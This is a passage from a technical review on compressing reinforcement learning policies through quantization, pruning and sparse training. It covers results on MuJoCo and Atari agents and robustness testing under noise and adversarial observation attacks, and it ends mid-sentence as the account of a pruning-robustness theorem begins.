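If the trained policy gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the rollout policy 0.20, the token gets a weight of 1.5 in the update. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) caps this weight at 2 so that a few tokens cannot dominate. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on responses of up to 20,000 tokens stayed close to its BF16 baseline with this correction, but its accuracy dropped noticeably without it. FP8 made generation 10% to 20% faster for this model, and 30% to 50% faster for a 30-billion-parameter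 mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The success at 20,000 tokens shows that long FP8 rollouts don't always collapse, but Xi and colleagues call such successes fragile and dependent on the model and data. They remove the mismatch by using the same FP8 rounding in the learner's forward pass as in the rollouts. This reduced the usual accuracy loss from more than 5% to about 1%, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained 16% faster overall than in BF16.

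*AIS* (2026) reports that the noise can help exploration early in training but causes instability as training converges. It proposes a correction that tightens when the mismatch becomes dangerous.

Matching the rollout and learner policies matters more at 4 bits. *HiFloat4 Format for End-To-End Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Large Language Models* compares precision combinations for a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems. With 4-bit rollouts, the model reached 82.0% accuracy with a 4-bit learner but only 78.0% with a BF16 learner, because the learner's higher precision widened the gap between the policies. A 4-bit learner with BF16 rollouts reached 86.9%, so the 4-bit rollouts still caused most of the accuracy loss. *QUADS* (2026) likewise concludes that reweighting alone is insufficient at 4 bits.

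Training with rounding also helps if the finished language model will run at low precision. In *QATFactory*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with 4-bit rollouts and simulated 4-bit rounding in the learner. It averaged 50.8% on five mathematics tests. A model that they trained in BF16 scored 52.1% before rounding and 48.1% after. Training with 4-bit rollouts and simulated rounding was also 1.23 times faster. They don't report the spread across training seeds, so the 2.7-point advantage is less certain than the speedup.

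These results suggest a precaution when training a PPO robot policy with 8-bit actors, a combination that Lam and colleagues' ActorQ experiments did not cover. The actors should record the probability that the rounded policy gave each action, and the learner should either use that probability in the correction or simulate the same rounding.

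## Pruning a policy that is already trained

Pruning can also start from a trained policy. The engineer chooses how to rank the weights and how many to remove from each layer, removes them all at once or in rounds, and then retrains the policy or leaves it as it is.

### Choosing what to remove

The most common criterion is magnitude, according to *Neural Network Compression for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Ivanov, Larionov and colleagues, 2024). Some alternatives use the curvature of the training loss to estimate how much the loss would rise without each weight. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) gives a reason why magnitude works. It bounds the performance lost to pruning by the policy's sensitivity times the size of the change in the weights. The size of the change is the square root of the sum of the squared weights removed. Magnitude pruning minimizes this change but does not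 account for the sensitivity. In the earlier example with five weights, removing −0.05 and 0.10 gives a change of 0.11, while removing 0.37 and −0.80 would give 0.88.

Global pruning ranks all the weights in the network together, while local pruning removes a set share from each layer. *On Lottery Tickets and Minimal Task Representations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vischer, Lange and Sprekeler, 2021) traces a bias in global ranking to how the weights are initialized. The popular Kaiming initialization gives smaller starting weights to layers with more inputs, with a standard deviation of √(2/n) in its usual form for n inputs. Hopper's first layer has 11 inputs, so its weights start with a standard deviation of 0.43, compared with 0.09 for a hidden layer with 256 inputs. If training preserves much of that difference, global ranking will remove mostly hidden-layer weights on Hopper, but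 mostly first-layer weights for an agent with 1,200 inputs.

Local pruning can use the same share everywhere, but the first and last layers are often small and sensitive. Ivanov and colleagues describe a rule that protects them by keeping this share of each layer's weights:

ε · (inputs + outputs) / (inputs × outputs)

A Hopper policy with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and ε = 10 keeps 95% of its first-layer weights, 8% of the weights between the hidden layers and all of its output weights. Overall, it keeps 12% of its weights.

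Pruning in rounds typically removes 20% of the remaining weights each time, so sparsity reaches 67% after five rounds, 89% after ten and 99% after twenty. This helps only if the policy trains between rounds. Otherwise the remaining weights don't change, and several small cuts by magnitude remove the same weights as one large cut.

A pruned policy can be retrained from its surviving weights as they are (fine-tuning) or after resetting them to their values from early in training (rewinding). *Exploring the Performance of Pruning Methods in Neural Networks* (2023) cites experiments on supervised models in which rewinding beat fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is harder in reinforcement learning because a policy damaged by pruning also collects worse training data. Some robot policies can first be repaired with supervised training. *SPAR* (2026) does this after pruning a model that turns camera images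 and instructions into robot actions. Because the success rate can still be too low, it then uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. This stage keeps the pruned backbone frozen and trains only a value estimator and the part of the model that produces the actions.

### Why removing whole neurons costs more

Suppose one neuron has the weights 0.9, 0.05, 0.6 and 0.1, and another has 0.8, 0.02, 0.7 and 0.04. Removing the four smallest weights gives a change of 0.12 by the measure above. Removing the second neuron also deletes four weights, but two of them are large, so the change is 1.06, nearly nine times as big.

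The gap is wider in a large layer. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, the smallest 10% of them account for about 0.05% of the sum of squares, while a typical 10% of the neurons account for 10%. Pruning a neuron also removes the same input from every neuron in the next layer. If the removed neuron's output averages 2 and one of its outgoing weights is 0.5, the receiving sum drops by 1 on average, and it drops at most steps. An engineer can add that average back through the receiving neuron's bias, which leaves only the variation uncorrected.

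Ivanov and colleagues likewise state that networks usually keep more accuracy with unstructured pruning than with structured pruning at similar sparsity. Their claim is about neural networks in general, and they did not test structured pruning on policies.

### Neuron pruning on MuJoCo

Lu and colleagues removed neurons from policies for the same 25 combinations of algorithm and task that they had quantized. They tested 14 pruning levels from 5% to 70% and described no retraining afterward. They ranked neurons by either the absolute values of their weights (L1) or the squares of their weights (L2). For each policy, they looked for the highest level that preserved at least 90% of the return. The table shows the higher of the L1 and L2 levels, followed by the reported change in return.

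| Task | TRPO | PPO | DDPG | TD3 | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5%: −10% | 10%: −5% | 5%: −21% | 5%: −21% | 5%: +1% |
| HumanoidStandup | 60%: +20% | 10%: −9% | 70%: +1% | 70%: +26% | 70%: 0% |
| Ant | 70%: +27% | 5%: −83% | 10%: −19% | 5%: −24% | 5%: −92% |
| Humanoid | 35%: +7% | 15%: −12% | 5%: −36% | 10%: 0% | 35%: −17% |
| Hopper | 45%: 0% | 30%: −64% | 5%: −10% | 5%: 0% | 20%: −5% |

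By their count, about 40% of the models did not survive more than 5% pruning, and 80% did not survive more than 50%. The first figure understates the damage, because six of the ten policies listed at 5%, the lowest level tested, had already lost more than a tenth of their return. The other four passed at 5% but at no higher level. SAC on HalfCheetah, for example, scored slightly above its baseline with 5% of its neurons pruned but lost more than a tenth of its return at 10%. This resembles the stability threshold in the control-loop example, but the returns at the failed levels are missing, so it is unclear how steep the drop was.

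The results are also inconsistent. Four policies listed with limits above 5% lost more than the rule allows, including PPO on Hopper, which had learned almost nothing before pruning. The limits in two tables differ for seven of the 25 policies, mostly by 5 percentage points. For SAC on Ant, one table lists a limit of 5%, with the return falling from 3,500 to 282, while the other lists a limit of 25%.

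Lu and colleagues conclude that removing 10% of a model with the L2 ranking is generally beneficial, but this is a poor default because 12 of their 25 policies have an L2 limit of 5%. They also prefer L2 to L1, but L2 did better in only 15 of 25 cases, which could easily be chance.

The most informative success is TD3 on Humanoid, which scored 5,040 before pruning and 5,046 after losing 10% of its neurons. Dynamic 8-bit quantization had cut the same algorithm's return on this task by 91%, so Humanoid policies don't collapse at every small error. Pruning hidden neurons doesn't round the observation, so the result fits the earlier suggestion that coarse rounding of the input caused the quantization losses.

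As with quantization, energy use tended to fall only when the return collapsed. Memory use fell by about 1%, and inference was not reliably faster. The tests ran on a workstation with two high-end graphics cards. On such a machine, the software around so small a network probably uses far more memory and energy than the network itself, so pruning might help more on a microcontroller.

### Were the HumanoidStandup policies using their networks?

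DDPG, TD3 and SAC all kept their returns on HumanoidStandup at 70% pruning. If the percentage refers to neurons, as seems likely from the method, only 9% of the weights between two pruned hidden layers remained, so the policies may have needed very little of their networks.

These policies may push the motors to their limits almost all the time, a possibility already raised for DDPG and TD3. The Farama Foundation's documentation for *Humanoid Standup* lists torque limits of −0.4 and 0.4 for the shoulder and elbow motors. Many policies enforce such limits with the tanh function, whose output flattens out near −1 and 1. If pruning reduces the input to tanh from 10 to 3, the torque falls only from 0.400 to 0.398.

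On the task where DDPG and TD3 each had the same return before and after dynamic quantization, their baseline returns in the pruning experiments match those in the quantization experiments to the second decimal. On the other four tasks, both algorithms' baselines differed between the experiments. Copied figures could still explain the matches.

Motors at their limits are a less likely explanation for SAC. Rounding to 8 bits reduced its return by 27% on the same task, so some changes in the network's calculations evidently affect its policy.

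A quick test would be to replace the policy with a constant action equal to its average output. If the return stays the same, the task cannot be used to tell whether pruning damages the policy. TRPO on Ant also needs this test. Its return rose from 769 to 979 at 70% pruning, but Ant gives 1 point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stands still for 1,000 steps scores about 1,000.

### What the lottery ticket hypothesis requires

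Lu and colleagues also claim that the lottery ticket hypothesis fails for deep reinforcement learning. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the hypothesis in 2019, and *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) quotes their wording. A dense network with random starting weights contains a subnetwork that, trained alone from those same starting weights, can match the full network's test accuracy in at most the same number of training iterations. For a policy, return takes the place of accuracy. A test works as follows:

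1. Save the random starting weights and train the full network.
2. Remove the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values.
4. Train this subnetwork for no longer than the full network.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, comparing each subnetwork with the full network and with a random subnetwork of the same sparsity.

The claim of failure is based on the large losses that most policies suffered after 50% pruning, without steps 3 and 4. That experiment tests whether a trained policy still works with parts missing. The hypothesis is that the remaining parts could have learned the task by themselves, which can be true even if the policy fails right after pruning. Removing whole neurons also makes the search less likely to find such a subnetwork. In image classification, a 2019 study by Liu and colleagues found that random subnetworks did as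 well as winning tickets under structured pruning.

### Direct tests in reinforcement learning

Yu, Edunov and colleagues (2019), in *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages*, had already run the procedure with A2C on three simple control tasks and nine Atari games. They pruned for 20 rounds and repeated the whole process three times per game. They reset the weights to their values from shortly after the start of training. They counted a subnetwork as a winning ticket if it beat a random subnetwork, even if it did not match the full network.

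Lottery tickets outperformed random subnetworks on all three control tasks and on many of the Atari games. The advantage was large on Assault, Seaquest and Berzerk but slight on Breakout and Centipede. Tickets had no advantage on Krull, because random subnetworks also did well there at the highest sparsity. On Kangaroo, the tickets learned a little even though the full network had failed to learn. Results varied a lot between repeats, so three repeats give only a rough idea of the advantage. Pruning in rounds and resetting to an early checkpoint both helped, but how much they helped differed between games.

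Vischer and colleagues tested whether a ticket's advantage in PPO and DQN agents comes from its connections or its starting weights. They compared four versions at each sparsity.

| Version | Remaining connections | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket | Chosen by pruning | Original |
| Shuffled weights | Chosen by pruning | Original, shuffled within each layer |
| Shuffled connections | Same number per layer, random positions | Original, shuffled within each layer |
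| Random | Random across the whole network | Newly drawn |

In fully connected networks, shuffling the starting weights made little difference, but shuffling the connections as well made performance fall at much lower sparsity. The starting weights mattered more in convolutional networks, the type used for Atari. These results support the claim that tickets exist but weaken the original explanation that they work because of lucky starting weights. The scores probably overstate the tickets' performance somewhat, because each comes from the best checkpoint of a run. The Atari runs were also short, at 2.5 million frames per round.

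Part of the advantage came from discarding inputs. Agents learned Walker2D to full performance with 11 of its 22 inputs, and Ant with 22 of 28. On CartPole, pruning removed the cart's position and speed, and an agent trained on only the pole's angle and angular velocity still succeeded. But an input that doesn't affect the return may still matter for safety. An agent that doesn't receive the cart's position could let the cart drift towards the end of its track without losing any reward until it gets there.

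Later work extends the finding to other ways of training. *Lottery Tickets in Evolutionary Optimization* (2023) found winning tickets on nine continuous-control tasks with evolution strategies, which improve a policy without backpropagation. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that language models can learn from rewards when only a random 1% of their weights are trainable. Nearly all of 20 random selections did at least as well as training every weight. But the other 99% stay in the model at their pretrained values, so this result does not show that they can be pruned.

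The lottery ticket hypothesis therefore has direct support in reinforcement learning, but its strict version, in which the ticket performs as well as the full network, holds only up to a sparsity that depends on the task. Finding a ticket also takes a lot of compute, since ten rounds of pruning require eleven training runs. Training a sparse network from the start avoids these repeated runs.

### Pruning with a teacher

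Vischer and colleagues also found that agents trained to imitate an expert could lose more weights than agents trained by reinforcement learning before performance fell. Their explanation is that an imitator doesn't have to explore. Livne and Cohen (2020), in *PoPS*, short for Policy Pruning and Shrinking, use imitation to repair a policy during pruning:

1. Train a large teacher policy and store its observations and outputs.
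2. Prune a copy of the teacher gradually, layer by layer, while training it to match the stored outputs.
3. If its score falls below a set threshold, stop pruning until it recovers.
4. When pruning can go no further, count the nonzero weights in each layer. Build a small dense network with about that many weights per layer.
5. Train this network from random weights to match the teacher, then repeat from step 2 until the size stops shrinking.

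The pruning schedule removes most weights early. After a fraction p of the pruning period, the sparsity is

final sparsity × [1 − (1 − p)³]

With a target of 90%, pruning reaches 79% halfway through. It then slows down, which gives the network time to adjust when few spare weights remain. The final network is dense, so it runs on ordinary hardware without special support for zero weights.

Livne and Cohen compare PoPS with two methods in which the pruned policy plays the game itself. One fine-tunes it by reinforcement learning, and the other also trains it on the teacher's outputs. The last two columns give the smallest tested size that still solved the task.

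| Task | Original parameters | PoPS | Reinforcement learning | With teacher's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 100,000 | 249 (0.25%) | 50% | 50% |
| Lunar Lander | 9,000 | 66 (0.73%) | 90% | 70% |
| Pong | 1.6 million | 15,000 (0.92%) | 80% | 20% |
| Pac-Man | 1.6 million | 4,000 (0.26%) | 11% | 10% |

The teacher's outputs alone brought modest gains except on Pong, so much of PoPS's advantage must come from something else. Livne and Cohen credit the stored experience, because training becomes unstable when a policy damaged by pruning generates its own experience. Rebuilding the network after each pruning stage may matter just as much, and the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

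The percentages partly reflect oversized starting networks. A linear rule using the pole's angle and angular velocity can balance CartPole, so a network with 100,000 parameters needs almost none of its capacity. "Solved" is also a looser standard than matching the teacher. On Pong, it means an average score above 18 out of 21, and the final policy scored 18.9. The teacher's score is reported only as "above 18", so a loss of up to two points could go unnoticed. The results don't include the spread across training seeds.

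A simpler method, which might work equally well, is to train dense networks of several small sizes to imitate the teacher and keep the smallest that performs well enough. Avé and colleagues did this with seven sizes on Breakout. Livne and Cohen argue that searching over layer sizes becomes impractical for large networks, and use pruning to guide the search. They did not test whether pruning finds smaller policies than trying a few sensible sizes would.

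## Pruning during training

PoPS prunes a network while the network imitates a teacher. An engineer can also prune during the original reinforcement learning run, so that the agent adjusts to each removal of weights while still learning the task. This requires a full training run but no teacher or separate repair stage.

### The cubic schedule

Gradual magnitude pruning starts with a dense network and sets its smallest weights to zero in many small steps, with training between them. Michael Zhu and Suyog Gupta proposed the usual schedule in 2017 for supervised learning. It has the same cubic shape as the schedule in PoPS. After a fraction p of the pruning period, the sparsity is the target times 1 − (1 − p)³. *The State of Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Graesser, Evci and colleagues, 2022) applies this schedule to reinforcement learning agents. Pruning starts after 20% of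 training and stops at 80%, so no more connections are removed during the last fifth of the run.

With a target of 95%, the sparsity a quarter of the way through the pruning period is 0.95 × (1 − 0.75³) = 54.9%. The table also shows how many weights would remain in a layer that started with 65,536.

| Pruning period completed | Training completed | Sparsity | Weights left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 65,536 |
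| One quarter | 35% | 54.9% | 29,542 |
| Half | 50% | 83.1% | 11,059 |
| Three quarters | 65% | 93.5% | 4,250 |
| All | 80% | 95.0% | 3,277 |

Each of the first three quarters of pruning removes 55% to 63% of the remaining weights, and the last removes 23%. Individual cuts are much smaller because each quarter contains many of them. Ivanov and colleagues, for example, pruned SAC actors 600 times, once every 1,000 steps.

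Engineers normally have to choose the target sparsity in advance. *Eau De Q-Network* (2025) describes a method for DQN-style agents that adapts both the pruning schedule and the final sparsity to the agent's learning pace.

### Replacing connections as training proceeds

Gradual pruning takes about as much computation as ordinary training because the network starts dense. Sparse training starts with only a small share of the possible connections and keeps that share constant. Graesser and colleagues tested three versions:

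- Static training picks the connections at random and never changes them.
- SET (sparse evolutionary training) regularly removes the connections with the smallest weights and adds the same number at random positions.
- RigL (short for "rigged lottery") removes connections in the same way, but adds new ones where the gradient of the training loss is largest.

SET and RigL are forms of dynamic sparse training, which replaces some of a network's connections during training while keeping their number fixed. At 90% sparsity, a layer with 65,536 possible connections has 6,554, and an update might replace 30% of these, or 1,966. Later updates replace fewer so that the network can stabilize.

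*Dynamic Sparse Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports higher returns than existing methods with half the memory and computation. As with other unstructured pruning, these savings depend on hardware and software that can skip missing connections.

### How sparse an agent can become

Graesser and colleagues compared gradual pruning with the three kinds of sparse training at sparsities from 50% to 99%. They trained DQN on three simple control tasks and 15 Atari games, and SAC and PPO on five MuJoCo tasks, with about ten seeds per setting. They also trained narrower dense networks with about as many weights as the sparse ones.

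The sparse networks almost always beat dense networks with the same number of weights. Gradual pruning often gave the best results, static training did poorly, and SET and RigL were in between. With SAC and DQN, SET and RigL on average preserved the full dense network's return up to about 90% sparsity, beyond which returns fell. PPO's results varied more between runs, so the differences were less clear.

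The limit also depended on the task. Agents for Ms. Pac-Man and Humanoid tolerated sparsity especially well, but on Qbert no method matched the dense network at any sparsity tested. Graesser and colleagues did not tune the sparse methods separately for Atari, so the results on those games may understate how well the methods can perform.

Replacing the standard convolutional network with a ResNet, a deeper network with shortcut connections around its layers, roughly tripled the Atari scores. Pruning the ResNet to 90% sparsity then raised the scores by another 50% (Obando-Ceron, Courville and Castro, 2024, *In value-based deep reinforcement learning, a pruned network is a good network*).

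RigL clearly outperforms SET in image classification, but in these experiments the two differed little at most sparsities, possibly because the gradients were noisy. Graesser and colleagues divided the mean of each weight's gradient by its standard deviation within a batch, and found average ratios as low as 0.01. Averaging over SAC's batches of 256 would raise such a ratio to only 0.16, so the averaged gradient would have the wrong sign about 44% of the time. Its size would then be a poor guide to where RigL should add a connection.

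The sparse networks kept a larger share of the connections in small layers, following the rule described earlier for protecting the first and last layers. This gave higher returns than making every layer equally sparse. On Atari, however, it doubled the arithmetic at the same overall sparsity, because convolutional layers apply each weight at many positions, and the small early layers apply theirs at the most. Two Atari policies with the same sparsity can therefore run at different speeds.

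### The actor needs fewer weights than the critic

Graesser and colleagues also varied how SAC divides a fixed number of weights between the actor and its two critics. The standard split gives the actor 34%. Reducing the actor's share to 10% rarely affected the return, but giving the critics only 10% to 20% lowered it. The drop was largest when the whole agent had a tenth or a fifth of its usual weights. Estimating returns therefore seems to require more capacity than choosing actions.

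This seems to conflict with Mastikhina and colleagues' finding that smaller actors perform worse. An actor given 10% of the usual total number of weights is 29% of its normal size, close to the 32% in Mastikhina and colleagues' mildest reduction. But Graesser and colleagues gave the freed weights to the critics, which may have compensated for the smaller actor.

### When pruning raises the return

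Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested whether pruning lets agents benefit from larger networks. They trained DQN and Rainbow, which adds several later improvements to DQN, on the same 15 Atari games with five seeds per game. They widened the ResNet's convolutional layers and pruned the networks gradually to 95% sparsity.

Dense agents performed worse as their networks widened, while pruned agents performed better. The best pruned agents scored almost 60% more than the original dense network for DQN and about 50% more for Rainbow. For DQN at three times the normal width, 90% and 95% sparsity improved performance by 33%, and 99% sparsity maintained it.

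Because these networks are wider than normal, they keep more weights than a normal-width network at the same sparsity. Tripling the width multiplies the number of weights between convolutional layers by nine, so keeping 5% leaves 45% of the original number. At five times the width, keeping 5% would leave 25% more weights than the original. The 50% gain at normal width is more relevant to an engineer who needs a small network, because that agent used only a tenth of the original weights.

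Width also helps to explain why two studies of PPO got different results at 99% sparsity. Graesser and colleagues' agents nearly collapsed, while those of Obando-Ceron and colleagues, with networks five times as wide, still performed well. The narrower networks had 64 neurons per hidden layer, so 1% of the 4,096 weights between two hidden layers is only about 41, compared with 1,024 in the wider networks.

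Pruning did not always raise the return. With the older convolutional network, DQN gained little, but Rainbow improved. Agents limited to 100,000 steps of experience gained nothing, though the same types of agent improved with much longer training. With widened SAC networks, pruning helped on Walker2d and Ant but not on the other three MuJoCo tasks, and it made no real difference to PPO. The gains are therefore best established for value-based agents with ResNets and long training runs.

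### Why a sparse agent can beat a dense one

One possible explanation is that pruning helps preserve plasticity, a network's ability to revise what it has learned, which tends to decline as training proceeds. DQN needs plasticity because its learning targets keep changing. It trains its estimate for an action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the reward is 1, γ is 0.99 and the estimated next value rises from 10 to 12, the target rises from 10.9 to 12.9, although nothing in the game has changed.

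Dormant neurons may be part of the same problem. Sokar and colleagues (2023) call a neuron dormant if its average absolute activation is at most a set fraction, usually a tenth, of the average for its layer. Such neurons contribute little to the output, so a network with many of them uses only part of its capacity.

Pruning may also reduce variance. DQN computes its targets from its own estimates, so when the estimates fluctuate, the targets do too. Dense networks also often produce similar or opposite gradients for different observations, so an update that corrects one estimate disturbs others.

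In four Atari games, Obando-Ceron and colleagues found that pruned networks had fewer dormant neurons, less variable value estimates and smaller weights overall. Gradients for different observations were also less correlated in the two games for which the paper shows them. These measurements don't establish what caused the higher scores. The drop in weight size is partly a direct result of deleting weights. If the weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, deleting the smallest 95% by magnitude roughly halves the square root of their summed squares.

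Comparing pruning with other treatments is a better test. Each treatment targets one possible cause of the gain, and if that cause explained the whole gain, the treatment should work as well as pruning.

| Treatment | Possible cause it targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinitializing dormant neurons | Inactive neurons | Worse than pruning |
| Periodically resetting the last layer | Lost plasticity | Worse than pruning and the untreated dense network |
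| Penalizing large weights or fixing their overall size | Growing weights | Worse than pruning |
| Training the final sparse network from the original starting weights | Too many connections | Worse than pruning and the dense network |
| RigL | Too many connections, or fixed ones | Worse than pruning |

Dormant neurons and large weights therefore probably don't explain the whole gain. The evidence against plasticity is weaker, because resetting the last layer did more harm than good and may not have been a fair test. None of the treatments reduced only the variance of the value estimates, so the contribution of lower variance is unknown. A poorly chosen learning rate doesn't seem to explain the gain either, since lower rates improved the wide dense networks but pruned ones still scored higher.

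### Fixed sparsity in very large networks

The failed attempt to train the final sparse network from the start suggests that gradual removal matters, but fixed sparsity can work in larger networks. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) removed random weights before training and never changed which connections remained. They trained SAC and DDPG on four of the hardest DeepMind Control tasks, using SimBa, an architecture with shortcut connections and normalization of inputs and hidden layers.

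Dense networks stopped improving at about 17 million parameters and got worse beyond that. At 109 million, returns rose with sparsity, to as much as 40% above the dense network's. At the default size of 4.5 million, a little sparsity raised returns slightly, but high sparsity reduced them greatly. Even at 90% sparsity, the large network has about 10.9 million trainable weights, more than twice as many as the default network. Fixed random connections may therefore work only when enough of them remain. SimBa's normalization could also explain why they worked here and failed in the earlier experiments.

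Ma and colleagues also measured the critic's effective rank on one task, Humanoid Run. The effective rank is the number of singular values of the critic's feature matrix above a threshold, and a low rank means that many features duplicate one another. The large dense critic had a lower rank than the default-sized one, and sparsity raised the large critic's rank towards the maximum of 256. This fits the idea that large dense networks waste capacity, but as with dormant neurons, the measurement doesn't prove the cause.

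These gains may come mostly from the critic. It is four times as wide as the actor and twice as deep, so its main layers contain about 32 times as many weights. Sparsity that helps such a critic learn may do little to shrink the deployed actor.

Which connections a network has can matter, as well as how many. *On the Interplay Between Sparsity and Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares sparse structures at equal network capacity. The best structure depends on whether the hidden layer's weights are trained or fixed. Connections based on spatial layout were not the best choice, even in tasks where that layout should matter.

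### Combining pruning with 8-bit rounding

Ivanov and colleagues combined gradual pruning with quantization. They pruned DQN networks and SAC actors, but not SAC critics, on the usual 20% to 80% schedule, then trained them for an extra 20% of the original steps with simulated 8-bit rounding. They used ten seeds on MuJoCo and five on Atari. The table gives the highest sparsity at which they saw no significant loss after both pruning and quantization.

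| Agent | Task | Sparsity | Reduction in weight storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Hopper, Swimmer | 99% | 400× |
| SAC | Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid | 98% | 200× |
| SAC | HalfCheetah | 80% | 20× |
| DQN, ResNet | Pong, Tutankham | 98% | 200× |
| DQN, ResNet | Boxing, Crazy Climber | 95% | 80× |
| DQN, older convolutional network | Pong, Tutankham | 95% | 80× |
| DQN, older convolutional network | Boxing, Crazy Climber | 80% | 20× |

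The last column multiplies the fourfold saving from 8-bit storage by the saving from pruning. Ivanov and colleagues give 100× for the older network on Pong and Tutankham, but 4 × 20 is 80. They judged losses in return from plots, without a numerical rule for how much loss was acceptable.

The limits are far higher than in Lu and colleagues' experiments, where removing 10% of the neurons from SAC policies on HalfCheetah reduced the return by more than a tenth. Ivanov and colleagues removed individual weights instead of neurons and let the policy adapt during training, both of which should allow more pruning. HalfCheetah policies tolerated the least compression, as they did in Kresse and Lampert's search for small quantized policies.

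The 400-fold figure overstates the reduction in memory because it includes only the weight values. A Hopper policy with 99% sparsity keeps about 691 of its 69,120 weights, which take 0.7 kB at 8 bits. Recording their positions takes about another 0.7 kB, and the 515 biases take 2.1 kB if they stay at 32 bits. The total is about 3.5 kB, an 80-fold reduction from the original 279 kB.

The experiments provide no evidence that quantization adds to the damage from pruning. Policies that were both pruned and quantized usually scored slightly higher than policies that were only pruned. But the quantized policies also trained for 20% longer, which could have offset a loss from rounding. A fair comparison would require training the pruned FP32 policies for the same number of extra steps.

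Rounding the remaining weights to 8 bits after pruning should do little additional damage. In the earlier example with five weights, pruning −0.05 and 0.10 changes the weights by 0.11, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. Rounding the other three weights to 8 bits leaves the total at 0.11. At 3 bits, rounding alone gives 0.26, and pruning first does not increase it because rounding would set the same two weights to zero.

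Near a stability threshold, pruning and quantization can still cause a large loss of return together even if neither does alone. In the control-loop example, the controller starts with k = 0.30 and fails below 0.20. If pruning lowers k by 0.07 and rounding lowers it by 0.05, the controller remains stable after either change alone, with k at 0.23 or 0.25. Both changes together lower k to 0.18, and the system diverges. An engineer who uses both methods therefore has to run the acceptance test on the policy with both applied, even if it passed with each separately.

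## Testing a compressed policy under disturbance

A compressed policy can pass every test in an undisturbed simulator even after losing most of its safety margin. In the control-loop example, lowering k from 0.30 to 0.21 only makes the system settle more slowly. If a heavier load raises the uncontrolled growth from 20% to 25% per step, the original controller still settles, because it multiplies x by 0.95 per step. The compressed controller multiplies x by 1.04, so x grows fiftyfold in 100 steps, a failure that only a test with the heavier load would reveal.

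### Noise, attacks and changed physics

Random noise is the simplest disturbance to test. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a typical test for trained policies, which adds Gaussian noise either to each observation before the policy receives it or to the action the policy chooses. The test clips noisy actions to the permitted range of −1 to 1.

An adversarial disturbance is the most harmful change that an algorithm can find within a set limit. The usual mathematical model is the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. The SA-MDP adds an adversary that replaces the true observation s with a nearby one, ŝ. The policy chooses its action from ŝ,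 but the environment continues from s. Similarly, a false GPS reading affects a car's steering but not its position.

In most MuJoCo tests, the adversary may change each entry of the normalized observation by at most ε, its budget. A common budget for Hopper is 0.075, or 7.5% of each entry's standard deviation.

When the dynamics change, the policy's observations remain accurate, but the same action has a different effect. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trains policies with the standard body masses and friction, then tests them with these values changed separately and together. Hopper's torso, for example, has a mass of 3.53 during training and a range of other values during testing. Body masses differ between robots, so *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* multiplies the mass by a factor instead of adding a fixed amount.

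A policy can tolerate one disturbance and fail under another. For example, a controller that reacts weakly to its sensors passes on little sensor noise, but it may respond too weakly to handle a heavier load.

### How attacks choose a false observation

Experiments on pruned policies have used four attacks, which choose a new false observation at every step:

- The random attack picks any observation within the budget.
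- The value-guided attack follows the critic's gradient towards the observation with the lowest estimated return.
- MAD (maximal action difference) looks for the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most, whether or not the change is costly.
- Robust Sarsa first learns to estimate the return of each action under the fixed policy, with training that keeps the estimates stable when the action changes slightly. It then looks for the false observation that leads the policy to the action with the lowest estimate in the true state.

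Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, added a stronger attack. If the policy is fixed, finding the worst sequence of false observations is a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the change it makes to the observation, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. They trained such adversaries with PPO and tested them on ordinary PPO agents. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes. The critic-based attack is closely related to the value-guided one.

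| Task | No attack | Random | Critic-based | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

On Ant, random noise lowered the agent's return by 7%, while the learned adversary made it run backwards. It is therefore hard to interpret a return under attack without knowing the attack and its budget. For policies trained to resist the older attacks, returns were also 5% to 26% lower under the learned adversary than under the strongest older attack.

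The MAD and Robust Sarsa attacks can make a quantized policy look more robust than it is. Both follow gradients through the policy, but rounding blocks these gradients, so the attack may fail and leave the observation almost unchanged. An engineer can pass gradients through the rounding step with the straight-through estimator, or use a learned adversary, which needs no gradients from the policy.

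The engineer should also search for attacks on each version separately. False observations computed for the FP32 original exploit that network's weaknesses, so replaying them on the compressed version overstates its robustness.

Some weaknesses come from the policy itself rather than the network that represents it. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that looks up the best move for each cell of a small grid in an exact table. An adversary that reports a neighbouring cell as the agent's position can make it hit a trap repeatedly. No change to a network's weights would fix this, because even the best policy for accurate observations is fragile when they are altered.

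### A theorem about pruning

James Pedley and colleagues argue in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* that pruning protects a policy against false observations. Their abstract states that "pruning never makes the policy less robust". The theorem behind this claim concerns the gap between a policy's return without an attack and its return under the worst possible attack, both discounted. It covers policies that draw actions from a bell curve of fixed width and policies that choose from a list of actions. The proof has four steps:

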